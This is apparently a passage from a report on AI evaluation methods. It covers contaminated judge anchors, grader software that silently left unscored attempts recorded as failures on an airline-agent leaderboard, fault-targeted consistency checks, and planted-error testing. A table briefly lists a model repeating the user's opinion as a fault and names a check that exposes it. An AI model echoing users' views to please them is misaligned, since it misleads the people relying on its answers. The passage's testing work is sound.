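Sunkavalli's preliminary test rejected both of the real panels studied, a panel of three human raters and a panel of six language models. For the language models, Sunkavalli used artificial anchors with contamination of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, measured as a correlation. The method estimated 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, so even the clean anchor looked badly contaminated. Adjusting the judges' scores gave much better estimates, but this required knowing the correct answers. Until a real panel passes the test, the best protection is to choose anchors whose makers did not rely on the judges or the judges' sources.

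### Graders that fail silently

A good answer key doesn't help if the grading software doesn't apply it. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined published results for AI agents that handle simulated airline customers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) had run nine models with two kinds of supporting software, the general-purpose Generalist and Tool-Calling, which was made for this test. On 41 tasks, the models scored 13 percentage points lower with Generalist than with Tool-Calling.

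The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and Generalist often stopped without formally ending the conversation, so the grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's. The software recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them under the same rule, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared.

Liu found three other errors. HAL's cost figures were exactly double in 70 of 134 runs, and 68% of the airline records listed the grader's actions as the agent's. On a second leaderboard, rescoring old files with newer software cut four scores by 59 to 82 points because the software misread how the agents had run. All these errors produced plausible numbers without stopping the software. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors in their data within five weeks.

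Rerunning the same grader would not have revealed the skipped conversations, because it would have skipped them again. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that the grader scored. Readers who saw a figure of 51% would have known immediately that almost half the attempts were unscored.

### Designing checks around suspected faults

Consistency checks remain useful where there is little independent evidence of the correct results, especially if testers design them to detect particular faults. The experiments with Weka's classifier suggest that more metamorphic relations of the same kind may add little.

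| Suspected fault | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|
| A classifier relies on the background | Replace the background and keep the animal |
| A model favours certain answer letters | Shuffle the options |
| A model repeats the user's opinion | Reverse the opinion in the prompt |
| Two programs share a misreading of the instructions | Ask the author for the correct output on a few inputs |
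| A grader skips some attempts | Submit an attempt that should pass, and count how many receive a grade |

A system built from different data or by a different method can be worth comparing with a model even if it is less accurate. Suppose model A makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers. A similar model also makes 50 errors, but 40 are the same as A's, so comparing their answers exposes only 10 of A's errors. A different system makes 200 errors but repeats only five of A's, so the comparison exposes 45.

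| Compared with A | Similar model | Different system |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements to review | 20 | 240 |
| A's errors exposed | 10 | 45 |
| A's errors missed | 40 | 5 |

The different system would be a poor choice for a vote, but it exposes far more of A's errors if people have time to review the disagreements.

Testers can measure what a check detects by planting errors, as mutation analysis does for programs. If a check catches 59 randomly chosen planted errors out of 59, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of errors of that kind. The result may not hold for harder material. *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors to test AI judges of mathematical proofs and found that they missed more errors in research-level work than in competition problems.

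To test whether a comparison can detect shared errors, the tester has to plant the same fault in both systems, for example by adding the same wrong labels to both sets of training data. If only one system has the fault, the two systems' outputs will usually differ, and the comparison will look better at detecting shared errors than it is.
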